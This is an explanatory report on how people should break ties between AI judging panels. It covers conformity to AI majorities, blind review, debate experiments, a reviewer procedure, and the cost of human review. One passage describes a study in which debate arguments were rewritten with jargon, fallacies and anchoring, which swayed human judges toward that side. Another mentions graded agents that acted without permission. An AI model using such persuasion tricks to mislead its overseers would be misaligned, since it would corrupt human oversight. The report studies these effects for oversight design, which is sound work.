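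The same thing could happen with an AI judge. Suppose an agent correctly fails one of the chatbot's replies but cites the wrong line of the price list. The clerk checks that line, sees that it is irrelevant to the question, and passes the reply. She has followed good practice but reached the wrong verdict. It would be a mistake to count her decision as distrust of AI, because the agent's wrong citation caused the error.

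The readers also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women who did not have cancer. With the 93 cases included, about 96% of their decisions to overrule an AI recall were right. Only about 7% of arbitrated cases involved cancer, so a reader with no other information had good reason to lean against recalling the woman.

Still, arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. The first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that were diagnosed later. After arbitration, only 8–9% of all women with these later-diagnosed cancers would have been recalled, compared with 5–6% under the usual system of two human readers.

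The readers always knew which verdict came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the images. In a later survey, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Many also said it was unreliable for women with earlier mammograms, which the readers could see but the AI did not use. Three-quarters of the 93 overruled cases had earlier images, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Warren and colleagues can't say how much of the overruling came from distrust and how much from what the readers saw in the images. There was also no majority to follow when one human reader and one AI disagreed.

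### A first impression with an ally

When a panel splits between two verdicts and a reviewer has to choose one, at least one agent will agree with her. This can make a wrong first impression harder to correct.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer to each question, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AIs' answers or think of a new one. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right.

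The teams did worst when their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time, a mistake they rarely made otherwise. According to Gor and colleagues, stronger teams were particularly prone to this mistake because they were more confident in their first answers. Expert reviewers might have the same weakness.

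But over the tournament, the teams' success at picking the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. They could see how each AI performed from round to round, and they learned which ones to trust on which subjects. Tsuchiya and Baba's crowdworkers received no such feedback after three practice questions. Most reviewers of AI panels probably aren't told later which of their rulings were wrong, either.

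### No direct test on judging panels

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who break ties for AI judging panels follow the majority. Such a test would need reviewers to rule on real disputes between AI judges, with only some reviewers shown how the agents voted. In the closest working example, the DREAM system, Ban and colleagues showed that people settle disputed cases more accurately than an AI adjudicator does. But DREAM has only two agents, and they are on opposite sides whenever a case reaches a person, so there is no majority to follow.

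Some evaluation studies compare AI judges with people who haven't seen the judges' verdicts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents in business software, AI judges labelled the agents' statements as grounded in the evidence or not. Two people then labelled 120 of them blind. Both accepted all 60 statements that the judges had called grounded, but of the 60 that the judges had called ungrounded, one person confirmed only 32 and the other only 30. The two people agreed with each other on 95% of the statements, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap.

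In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author checked whether 50 medical answers expressed enough uncertainty, without seeing any of the AI verdicts. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the human label 16 times and stricter once. Three other AI judges also leaned toward leniency. Deferring to a majority of these judges would be hard to justify, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

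In both studies, people couldn't follow the agents because they couldn't see the agents' verdicts. Neither study had a comparison group that could see them, so we don't know how often seeing the verdicts would have changed people's judgments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also left out the cases on which its AI judges remained divided, which are the ones a tie-breaker would receive.

A simple experiment could test whether reviewers follow the majority. Researchers could take disputes with known answers and give every reviewer the same two arguments, one for each verdict. They would tell one group that two of three agents supported the first verdict, and another group that two supported the second. Any consistent difference between the groups' rulings would come from the vote count, and would be conformity if the count carries no information. A third group would see the arguments but no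 count, to show how reviewers rule on the arguments alone. Including a few disputes in which the majority's argument contained an obvious mistake would help show which reviewers were reading the arguments.

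## How a reviewer should work through a case

A debate record can save a reviewer a lot of work because the agents have already picked out the sentences that matter and looked for mistakes in each other's reasoning. But the record also contains their verdicts, which can sway her for bad reasons, as researchers found in the conformity experiments. If she doesn't read the record, her verdict is independent, but she may miss something that an agent noticed. A protocol can provide some of both benefits by having her write down a verdict before she reads the record.

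### What the debate record adds

Ban and colleagues tested whether the record helps reviewers decide cases that DREAM's two agents had failed to settle. Three crowdworkers voted on each passage, with or without the agents' final arguments.

| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Correct on irrelevant passages | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Correct on relevant passages | 89.6% | 94.6% |
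| Balanced accuracy | 87.3% | 92.0% |

The workers improved on both classes, so the arguments didn't simply push them toward one label. The record cut their error rate, measured by balanced accuracy, by more than a third.

This is the most direct evidence for showing reviewers the record, but the correct answers weren't fully independent of AI arguments. Seven graduate-level specialists set those answers, each after seeing reasons for and against relevance written by Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of DREAM's agents. If similar arguments influenced the specialists and the crowdworkers in the same direction, the workers would seem more accurate than they were.

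Ban and colleagues also don't say how many cases were in the test. The specialists labelled 700 cases, and the agents left only about 24 of them unsettled. An accuracy of 84.9% requires at least 53 cases, so the test must have included others, and it is unclear who set the correct answers for those.

DREAM's record is also unusually balanced, with one argument for each label, whereas a panel that splits 2–1 would produce two arguments for one side.

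To catch workers who weren't reading the passages, Ban and colleagues filled about a tenth of each batch with check cases. Each check paired a definitely relevant passage with two conflicting arguments from unrelated subjects, so a worker who relied on the arguments alone would have struggled to pass. A batch counted only if the worker got every check right.

### Hiding one reader's decision from the next

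Breast screening offers far more data on what happens when one person can see another's decision. In England, the screening software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the results of 1.12 million women at 43 centres. The second reader worked blind for about a third of them.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made almost no difference. On a woman's first screening, the second reader recommended recall about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall.

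Blind reading was also associated with slightly fewer unnecessary recalls. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blind, compared with 20.6% where they weren't, while the number of cancers found per woman screened was about the same. Differences between centres probably explain some of this, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, and hiding their decisions can't have affected them because they went first. However, blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls at the six centres that used both methods.

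de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied a Scottish service in which the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. Across 83,265 examinations, second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less. The data didn't record who had looked at the first opinion, so deference is only the likeliest explanation, and de Vries and colleagues found no effect on the number of cancers detected. Still, a reviewer of AI verdicts might defer to a well-known model in the same way, which is a reason to hide the models' names.

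A second reader's independent opinion reveals any disagreement with the first, so if she follows the first reader, the case may never reach arbitration. A tie-breaker gets the case only after the disagreement is known. In the Scottish service, the arbiter sees both earlier opinions, but because they conflict, she can't simply agree with both. The screening evidence is therefore a stronger argument for hiding one reviewer's verdict from another than for hiding the agents' verdicts from the person who breaks their tie.

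### People as judges of AI debates

Researchers have also studied AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. In a typical experiment, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. A comparison group hears from a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The debaters cited sources, and participants could question the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and about half of their participants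 started with a false belief about the topic. Both teams recorded people's answers before and after the AI arguments.

| Experiment | Arguments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Both sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Both sides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

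In the COVID-19 experiment, the opposing argument helped mainly by keeping people from giving up right answers. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people corrected 45% of their wrong first answers after a debate and 46% after hearing one adviser. But they abandoned only 15% of their right first answers after a debate, compared with 31% after hearing one adviser.

Debate did less for people who were confidently wrong. They corrected a third of their answers, while people with low confidence corrected about 60%.

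Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. Their debate group happened to start well below 50%, so random guessing alone would have raised its score to about 50%. The final score of 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing.

Neither experiment tested what happens when one side argues misleadingly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each read one debate in which two sides accused different suspects in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to make it longer, fill it with jargon, include logical fallacies or fix the reader's attention on early information. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The sample was too small to show which technique was responsible. The researchers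 had kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arguments not selected this way may have less effect.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. They chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not that speaker was right. But there were only four stories, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story, so the innocent suspect may just have looked guiltier in the two stories where the wrong side spoke first. Showing each reviewer the arguments in a random order takes almost no effort, so a protocol can include this safeguard without waiting for better evidence.

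Among participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Focusing on the evidence may have helped them, or they may have been better at the task to begin with. Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%). But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may just have called the side they had rejected biased.

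Liu and colleagues' participants never saw the original stories, only what the debaters chose to include. A reviewer with the source in front of her can check each side's account, which should make style matter less, though none of the three experiments tested this.

### Blind review in practice

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, used blind review to settle disagreements between two systems for grading AI agents on office tasks and other work. One system combined an AI judge with programs that checked the agent's logs and files, and the other used an AI judge alone. In 27 cases, only the combined system reported a problem. Twelve were safety violations, such as acting without permission, and 15 were failures to recover from a technical error.

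Ye and colleagues had two doctoral students review each case separately. The students received the task, a record of the agent's actions, the logs and any files the agent had produced, but they didn't know which system had reported a problem. The researchers also mixed in 100 cases on which the systems agreed, half with a reported problem and half without, and didn't tell the students which cases were in dispute.

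These extra cases served as controls. The combined system had reported a problem in every disputed case, so a reviewer who tended to find fault would have sided with it whether or not there was good reason. But the human verdict was "no problem" in 48 of the 50 cases that both systems had passed, so the students weren't finding fault everywhere.

On the disputed cases, the human verdict matched the combined system in all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases. In the other two recovery cases, it matched the plain AI judge once and neither system once. Matching neither shouldn't be possible on a yes-or-no question, and Ye and colleagues don't explain it.

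The controls increased the workload from 27 cases to 127. That may be worthwhile in a one-off study, but a team that breaks ties every day could mix in far fewer controls.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) offers a contrast between blind and non-blind checking. Language models answered pairs of questions about imaginary conflicts, identical except that the two countries had swapped roles. An AI judge then scored five kinds of unequal treatment from 0 to 3. In an early, non-blind round, 20 people could see the judge's scores while checking them, and they accepted 80.6%.

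For the final study, two students scored 50 pairs without seeing any AI scores. Each student saw the pairs in a different random order, and the order of the answers within each pair was also random. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave exactly the same score as a student only about 45% of the time, while the students matched each other 66% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable with the early round's 80.6% acceptance rate, because the judge's instructions had changed and two AI judges had strongly disagreed on half of the 50 pairs. Accepting a score is also easier than arriving at the same one independently. Even so, the early acceptance rate clearly doesn't mean that people would have given those scores themselves.

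The students agreed fairly well even on the pairs that had most divided the AI judges. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.67 on those pairs and 0.81 on random pairs. Careful people can therefore sometimes settle such disputes consistently without reading any AI arguments.

### A procedure for one case

The procedure below draws on this evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and the support for each step varies.

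| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Judge the case blind and record a verdict and a confidence rating | Indirect: people's answers shift when they see AI labels first |
| 2. Note the likely cause of the deadlock | Untested |
| 3. Read the case for each verdict, without names or vote counts | Direct for reading the arguments (Ban and colleagues); indirect for hiding names and counts |
| 4. Check the cited evidence against the source | A correlation only (Liu and colleagues) |
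| 5. Give a final verdict and a reason | Untested |
| 6. If no verdict is justified, answer "undecidable" | Untested |

The blind verdict is most clearly useful for tracking how often reviewers change their minds after reading the agents' arguments, and in which direction. It may not make the final verdict more accurate. Writing down a first impression could make a reviewer more attached to it, and the trivia players described earlier had trouble abandoning a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it. The form should therefore call the blind verdict provisional.

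At this stage, the reviewer will often have to guess why the agents disagreed, since she hasn't yet read their arguments. But if a document is clearly missing or the grading rule doesn't cover the case, she can send the case to someone who can fix the problem before she spends time on the arguments.

Deleting the score isn't enough to hide the vote count, because when two agents support one verdict and one supports the other, showing three separate arguments reveals the split. The software could show one argument for each verdict, but this might leave out a point that only one agent made. A model could instead merge each side's arguments into a single text, keeping the two texts about the same length, but someone would need to check that merging didn't introduce mistakes. Either way, the software should remove phrases such as "as the other two agents noted".

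When checking the evidence, the reviewer should read the text around each quotation and look for anything that neither side mentioned. A bad citation isn't enough to reject an agent's verdict, since the verdict can still be right, as with the AI's misplaced marks on mammograms.

The written reason should name the fact or rule that settled the case, so a colleague can check it. An "undecidable" answer needs a reason too, such as a missing page or a rule with two possible meanings. Otherwise reviewers may answer "undecidable" when a case is merely difficult.

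### A relevance case from start to finish

The accepted answer to the earlier question about when a bridge opened is 1932. Suppose DREAM's agents are deadlocked over this passage: "Work began in 1924. Builders finished the bridge in January 1932, and the first trams crossed it in February to test the deck."

The reviewer reads the question, the answer and the passage. She records "relevant" with a confidence of 60 out of 100, because the bridge was finished and trams were crossing it in 1932. She suspects an unclear rule caused the deadlock, since she doesn't know whether a passage has to mention the opening or just make the date easy to work out.

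She then opens the two arguments, which appear in random order. The argument for "relevant" is that the bridge must have been open by February 1932, and it quotes the words "the first trams crossed it in February". The argument for "irrelevant" is that finishing a bridge isn't the same as opening it, and that the passage never mentions an opening.

She finds the quoted words in the passage and sees that the quotation stops just before "to test the deck", which shows that the passage describes a test run rather than an opening. She rereads the rest of the passage for an opening date that both agents might have missed, but finds none.

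Next she checks DREAM's instructions to its agents, which require a passage to give the answer directly, without relying on implication or common sense. That settles her question about the rule, so she changes the cause from "unclear rule" to "agent's mistake". Her final verdict is "irrelevant", with a confidence of 90. Her stated reason is that the passage dates the completion and a test run but not the opening.

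She doesn't look up the bridge's history, because under DREAM's rules she judges only whether the passage supports the accepted answer. Even if an encyclopedia confirmed that the bridge opened in 1932, this passage would still be irrelevant.

For the same reason, a gap in the passage doesn't make a case like this undecidable. A passage that doesn't support the answer is irrelevant. But if the accepted answer had been "the following year", with no indication of which year came before, the reviewer couldn't have compared it with the passage. She would have answered "undecidable" and reported the faulty answer.

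### When to add a second reviewer

DREAM uses three reviewers for every case, which is affordable at crowdwork prices. But a team with expert reviewers will usually want to add a second reviewer only when the verdict is more likely to be wrong.

Low confidence is one warning sign that a reviewer's decision may be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more. The right confidence threshold depends on the reviewers and the material, so a team should set its own using cases with known answers.

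A change of verdict after reading the arguments may be another reason to send a case to a second reviewer. Going by Rahman and colleagues' figures, people who changed their answer after a debate were right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for those who kept it, though this gap could be due to chance. Under this rule, the bridge case would go to a second reviewer, who could quickly confirm the verdict by reading the end of the tram sentence.

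A second reviewer is also useful when the verdict depends on how the reviewer interprets an unclear rule, since a disagreement would show that the rule needs clarifying. If a mistake would have serious consequences, a second review can be justified no matter how confident the first reviewer is.

The second reviewer should follow the same steps without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or reason. Discussion between reviewers may not help much. When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate they had all read, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining separate answers did little better. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%.

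If that pattern holds for trained reviewers, the second reviewer mainly helps by showing which verdicts are in doubt. When the two disagree, they can compare their reasons. If neither has missed something, a third person can decide. The team should also send a second reviewer a few randomly chosen verdicts that the first reviewer was confident in and didn't change, because nothing else in the procedure would catch a reviewer who is confidently wrong.

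## How much reliability the human step adds

A reviewer can improve only the verdicts that reach her. If the museum's panel escalates 50 of its 1,000 cases, the other 950 verdicts stand, including any that the agents agreed on but got wrong. Without her, the museum would have decided the 50 by some fallback rule, such as taking the majority view, and would have gotten some of them right. Her contribution is therefore the number of those 50 cases she gets right minus the number the rule would have gotten right.

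### A formula for the gain

Let e be the share of cases that the panel escalates, and a its accuracy on the rest. On the escalated cases, the fallback rule is right on a share m, and the reviewer is right on a share h when she decides independently. Without her, overall accuracy is

(1 − e)a + em

Suppose she simply adopts the rule's verdict on a share d of the escalated cases and decides the others herself. Accuracy becomes

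(1 − e)a + e[dm + (1 − d)h]

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves

gain = e(1 − d)(h − m)

The panel's accuracy on agreed cases is the same with or without a reviewer, so a reviewer can add as much reliability to a poor panel as to a good one.

Suppose the museum escalates 5% of its cases. On these, the majority is right 60% of the time and the reviewer is right 85% of the time when she decides for herself, but she adopts the majority's verdict in half of them. Her review then raises overall accuracy by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, she copies 25 verdicts, decides 25 herself and gets about six more right than the majority would have. If she never copied, the gain would be 1.25 points, or 12 to 13 verdicts.

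The formula assumes that h and m are the same on the cases she copies as on the cases she decides herself. A shrewd reviewer would copy mainly when the majority was probably right. If the majority is right on 80% of the cases she copies and 40% of the others, m is still 60% overall, but the gain rises to 1.1 points. If those two rates are swapped, the gain falls to 0.1 points. In the advice experiments, people could hardly tell right majorities from wrong ones, so assuming equal rates is a reasonable starting point.

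Few studies allow an estimate of d. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) provide a rough one in *CoworkerBench*. They tested AI agents on simulated days of office work, and an AI judge decided whether each agent had met requirements such as not offering an advertiser a slot before the sales manager approved it. Human reviewers graded the same requirements blind, then saw the judge's rulings and could change their answers. Their disagreement with the judge fell from 6.9% of answers to 3.7%. If deference caused the whole drop, d was about 46%, but some reviewers were probably correcting their own mistakes. The number of rulings that both reviewers rejected fell from 20 to 6 after they saw the judge's rulings, then returned to 20 after they discussed the cases with each other.

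### What the fallback rule would have decided

The value of m depends on which rule the reviewer replaces. In three studies, people settled disagreements between two AI judges, so we can check how often the rule of always siding with one particular judge would have matched the person's verdict. In one of these studies, *Peerify* (2026), two models labelled how well the evidence supported each claim made in reviews of scientific papers. A person who didn't know which model had chosen which label settled their disagreements.

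| Study | Rule | Person's verdict matched the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Peerify* | Take GPT-5 mini's label over Claude Sonnet 4.6's | About 49% |
| *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* | Take Gemini's verdict over phi4-mini's | 56.9% |
| Li and colleagues, JudgeBench cases | Take GPT-6's verdict over JEV's | 82.6% |

When one judge is much stronger than the other, a human reviewer has little left to correct. On JudgeBench, the reviewer would have reversed only one of GPT-6's disputed verdicts. In *Peerify*, by contrast, the reviewer rejected both labels in about a tenth of the disputes and supplied a third label, so no rule that chooses between the original two could have got those disputes right.

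The percentages in the table aren't quite m, because they are calculated as if the person were always right. If a reviewer is right on 85% of yes-or-no disputes and an independent rule is right on 60%, the two will agree on 57%, almost exactly the figure for Gemini. A team that took the reviewer's verdicts as the truth would conclude that she is 43 points more accurate than the rule, when the real difference is 25. To measure h and m properly, the team needs a separate set of trusted answers to the disputed cases.

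### What DREAM's 95.2% measures

Ban and colleagues have such a set for DREAM. They summarise the results as 95.2% labelling accuracy "with only 3.5% human involvement". The 95.2% is the balanced accuracy on the cases that the agents settled themselves. No reviewer saw those cases, though a reader could easily think that people helped produce the figure.

| Who decided | Cases scored | Balanced accuracy |
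|---|---|---|
| A single AI judge | All | 73.9% |
| Crowdworkers, three votes per case | All | 93.8% |
| DREAM's agents | Only those they agreed on | 95.2% |
| DREAM with an AI adjudicator | All | 93.3% |
| DREAM with human adjudicators | All | 95.1% |

DREAM with people is 21.2 points better than a single judge. Debate and an AI adjudicator account for 19.4 of those points, and replacing the AI adjudicator with crowdworkers adds the other 1.8. Only the comparison between the AI adjudicator and the crowdworkers isolates the human step, because the agreed labels stay the same and both receive the same disputes.

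The 1.8-point advantage of human adjudicators over the AI adjudicator comes from roughly a dozen verdicts among about 24 escalated cases. The test set has 488 irrelevant passages and 212 relevant ones. With the AI adjudicator, DREAM was right on 90.0% of the irrelevant passages and 96.7% of the relevant ones. With human adjudicators, it was right on 91.8% and 98.4%, a difference of about nine irrelevant passages and three or four relevant ones.

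Subtracting the agents' correct labels from each total leaves the crowdworkers right on about 22 of the 24 cases and the AI adjudicator right on about 10. These counts are approximate because the published percentages don't convert to whole numbers of cases. A coin toss would have got about 12 right. The AI adjudicator was a weak comparison for the crowdworkers because it was another copy of Llama 3.3, the model that had just argued both sides without settling the question.

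The crowdworkers' lead is probably not due to chance. They were right and the AI wrong on at least 12 of the cases, and the reverse can have happened only about twice. But the size of the lead is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the gain across all 700 cases runs from 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, and it doesn't account for mistakes in the expert labels.

Small changes to the debate affected accuracy about as much as human review did. When Ban and colleagues swapped the agents' starting positions, balanced accuracy on the agreed cases fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. When they raised the temperature from zero to 0.6, it fell to 93.1%. A team that adds reviewers without testing these settings could lose as much accuracy in the debate as it gains from the reviewers.

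### Replacing the weak adjudicator

Nobody appears to have repeated DREAM's comparison using a 2026 frontier model as the adjudicator. If such a model were right on 80% of the escalated cases and people were still right on 92%, the human step would add only 0.4 points. Results from other tasks suggest that a strong model could reach 80% on some kinds of dispute.

Li and colleagues tested escalation from one AI judge to another. JEV, the cheap judge, kept its high-confidence verdicts and passed the rest to GPT-6. On JudgeBench, JEV alone was 12 points less accurate than GPT-6. Escalating 65% of the cases closed 94% of that gap, which raised overall accuracy by about 11 points, or about 17 more correct verdicts for every 100 cases escalated. The overall gain is much larger than the gain from DREAM's human step, mainly because JEV escalated far more cases.

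People can also be less accurate than the model they replace. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 57.6% for people. If those rates held for a panel's disputes, and the panel escalated 5% of its cases, using these participants instead of GPT-5.2 would lower overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The comparison puts the people at a disadvantage because they weren't experts, while GPT-5.2 was already right 84.9% of the time before reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read the debates, although that drop could be due to chance.

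There is less evidence on how AI compares with experts. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5 decide which of 251 medical papers met the criteria for three research reviews. The two people disagreed on seven papers, and GPT-5 matched the senior researcher's final decision on all seven. With so few cases, its true rate of agreement could be as low as 59%. The criteria were fairly explicit, such as whether a study reported infections five years after surgery, so most of the disputes could probably be settled by checking the text.

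A larger medical study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), compared AI judges with individual doctors, using 1,000 AI-written answers graded by ten physicians. On average, a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of all ten on 87.8%. Measuring both against a majority is fairer than comparing a model's agreement with the group to one doctor's agreement with another, the flawed comparison that He and colleagues identified in software ratings. These figures cover all the answers, not just the disputed ones, so the difference could be wider on hard cases.

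The doctors could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical doctor abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Human reviewers may therefore be better at recognising cases they shouldn't decide. The formula doesn't count this possible advantage because it treats every case as having a right or wrong verdict.

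Stronger models help less when people disagree. In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people labelled 470 comments from peer reviews. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human label on 97.2% of the comments where the people agreed unanimously and 74.6% of those where they split. A panel of open-weight models matched it on 70.3% of the split comments, only five fewer out of 118. But a single person wouldn't necessarily do better than the first panel's 74.6%, because a randomly chosen member of the group matches the majority 80% of the time in a 4–1 split and 60% in a 3–2 split.

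An unclear standard limits a stronger model too, as it did when GPT-5.5 regraded the olympiad proofs in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*.

So DREAM's 1.8 points probably overstate what crowdworkers would add today. Their advantage is most doubtful where a careful reading of the text is enough to determine the answer, as in DREAM's task. People who know the subject or have authority over the rules may still add reliability, but these comparisons don't measure how much.

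### How reliable the reviewers are

A reviewer with h = 85% is wrong in roughly one dispute out of seven. A team often has to guess h from how well its reviewers agree.

In the study by Barres and colleagues, two blind reviewers agreed on 90.4% of the requirements they both graded (kappa 0.61), so they disagreed on about one in ten. If both were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 95% of the time, since

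0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905

That estimate is optimistic because two people who misread a requirement in the same way still agree with each other. It also covers every requirement, and most were easy to grade. On requirements about keeping confidences, such as not hinting at a colleague's private affairs, the reviewers agreed on only 78.8% of answers. By the same calculation, each reviewer would be 88% accurate on those requirements.

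An agent passed a simulated day only if it met every requirement, so disagreement over a single requirement could change the verdict for the whole day. Two blind reviewers reached the same verdict on 73.9% of days. The AI judge, usually DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with a reviewer on 93.1% of requirements and 81.8% of days, more often than a second reviewer did. By that measure, replacing the judge with one human reviewer might not have improved the verdicts.

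After discussion, the reviewers agreed with each other on 98.7% of requirements, and the judge matched 97.8% of their shared verdicts. These figures are much higher than the blind ones, but the blind figures are the better guide to what an independent reviewer adds. By the time the reviewers reached these later verdicts, they had seen the judge's rulings, and Barres and colleagues acknowledge that this could only have drawn them toward the judge.

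Two experts can agree and still be wrong. Vivekanantha and colleagues had the senior researcher recheck seven papers on which GPT-5 disagreed with both human reviewers, and the researcher sided with GPT-5 on four.

A high rate of settled disputes does not show that the verdicts are accurate either. Philipp and colleagues graded another 18,000 answers with only two physicians each. They initially had no majority on 2,770, and a tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of those (91.6%). But when two people are split between "correct" and "incorrect", any third verdict, even a random one, creates a majority. The 91.6% mainly reflects how often the tenth physician was willing to answer. The extra votes also created 120 new ties, because the tenth physician regraded every answer to a question, including some on which only one of the first two had given a verdict.

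### One reviewer or three

If three reviewers are each right on 85% of disputes and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right

3 × 0.85² − 2 × 0.85³ = 93.9%

of the time. Most of the benefit is available without paying for three reviews on every case. The first two reviewers will disagree on 25.5% of cases, and only then can a third vote change the result. For the museum's 50 disputes, assuming nobody copies the agents:

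| Arrangement | Reviews | Verdicts expected to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' majority view | 0 | 30 |
| One reviewer | 50 | 42–43 |
| Two reviewers, plus a third if they disagree | 113 | 47 |
| Three reviewers on every case | 150 | 47 |

One reviewer corrects 12 or 13 verdicts in 50 reviews. Adding a second reviewer, and occasionally a third, corrects four or five more and takes another 63 reviews. Accuracy across all 1,000 replies rises by 1.25 percentage points with one reviewer and by 1.7 with the larger group.

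Real reviewers share some mistakes, so voting improves their accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. DREAM's crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.62 when they could read the agents' arguments. If relevant and irrelevant cases were about equally common, two workers agreed 81% of the time. Independent workers would agree that often if each were right 89% of the time, and a majority of three would then be right on 97% of cases. The actual majority had a balanced accuracy of 92.0%, which suggests that the workers tended to make mistakes on the same passages. DREAM doesn't report how often a single worker was right, so its data can't show whether the second and third votes were worth paying for.

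### The cost of a corrected verdict

If one review costs c, the cost of each additional correct verdict is

c / [(1 − d)(h − m)]

With the museum's figures (h = 85%, m = 60%), a reviewer who always decides for herself corrects one verdict for every four cases she reviews. If she copies the majority half the time, she corrects one for every eight. If she charges $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, a corrected verdict costs $40 in the first situation and $80 in the second.

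DREAM's crowdworkers were far cheaper. Ban and colleagues paid about $506 for three votes on each of 4,056 cases, or 12.5 cents per case. The workers earned $7.50 an hour, so if the whole sum went to wages, they averaged 20 seconds per vote. That is very little time to read a passage and two arguments, and closer reading would likely cost more.

The table below applies DREAM's costs to its full run of 116,622 cases. It assumes that people are right on 92% of the escalated cases, as they were in the small test, and varies the accuracy of the AI adjudicator they replace.

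| AI adjudicator's accuracy | Verdicts people correct | Gain over all cases | Cost per corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,109 | 1.8 points | $0.24 |
| 60% | 1,298 | 1.1 points | $0.39 |
| 80% | 487 | 0.4 points | $1.04 |
| 90% | 81 | 0.07 points | $6.24 |

The first row is close to the result with Llama 3.3. At about 24 cents each, the corrections were good value for a dataset that other researchers will use as a reference. The last row shows what the same $506 would buy if the alternative were a model nearly as accurate as the workers.

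A strong AI adjudicator is cheap. At the price Li and colleagues report for GPT-6, about $12 per 1,000 judgments, deciding all 4,056 cases would cost around $49, and somewhat more if the model had to read long arguments. Before hiring reviewers, a team could have both the model and a few people decide 200 escalated cases that already have trusted answers. A test that size would easily detect a difference as large as DREAM's, but it would miss one of two or three points.

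## Errors the agents agree on

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot whether a student ticket covers the special exhibition, and the chatbot says yes. All three agents find "includes all galleries" in the price list and grade the reply correct, but they miss the footnote that excludes special exhibitions. Because they agree, the software records "correct" and the ticket clerk never sees the case.

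False consensus occurs when all the agents give the same wrong answer. A better tie-breaker can't fix it, because she only sees cases where the agents disagree. It would hardly matter if agents made mistakes independently. Three agents that were each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions would then all be wrong together in only 1 of 1,000 cases, but real panels are unanimously wrong far more often.

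### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli asked nine models from seven companies to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51 (5.1%).

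Kohli expresses this overlap as a number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel does. The formula comes from survey sampling:

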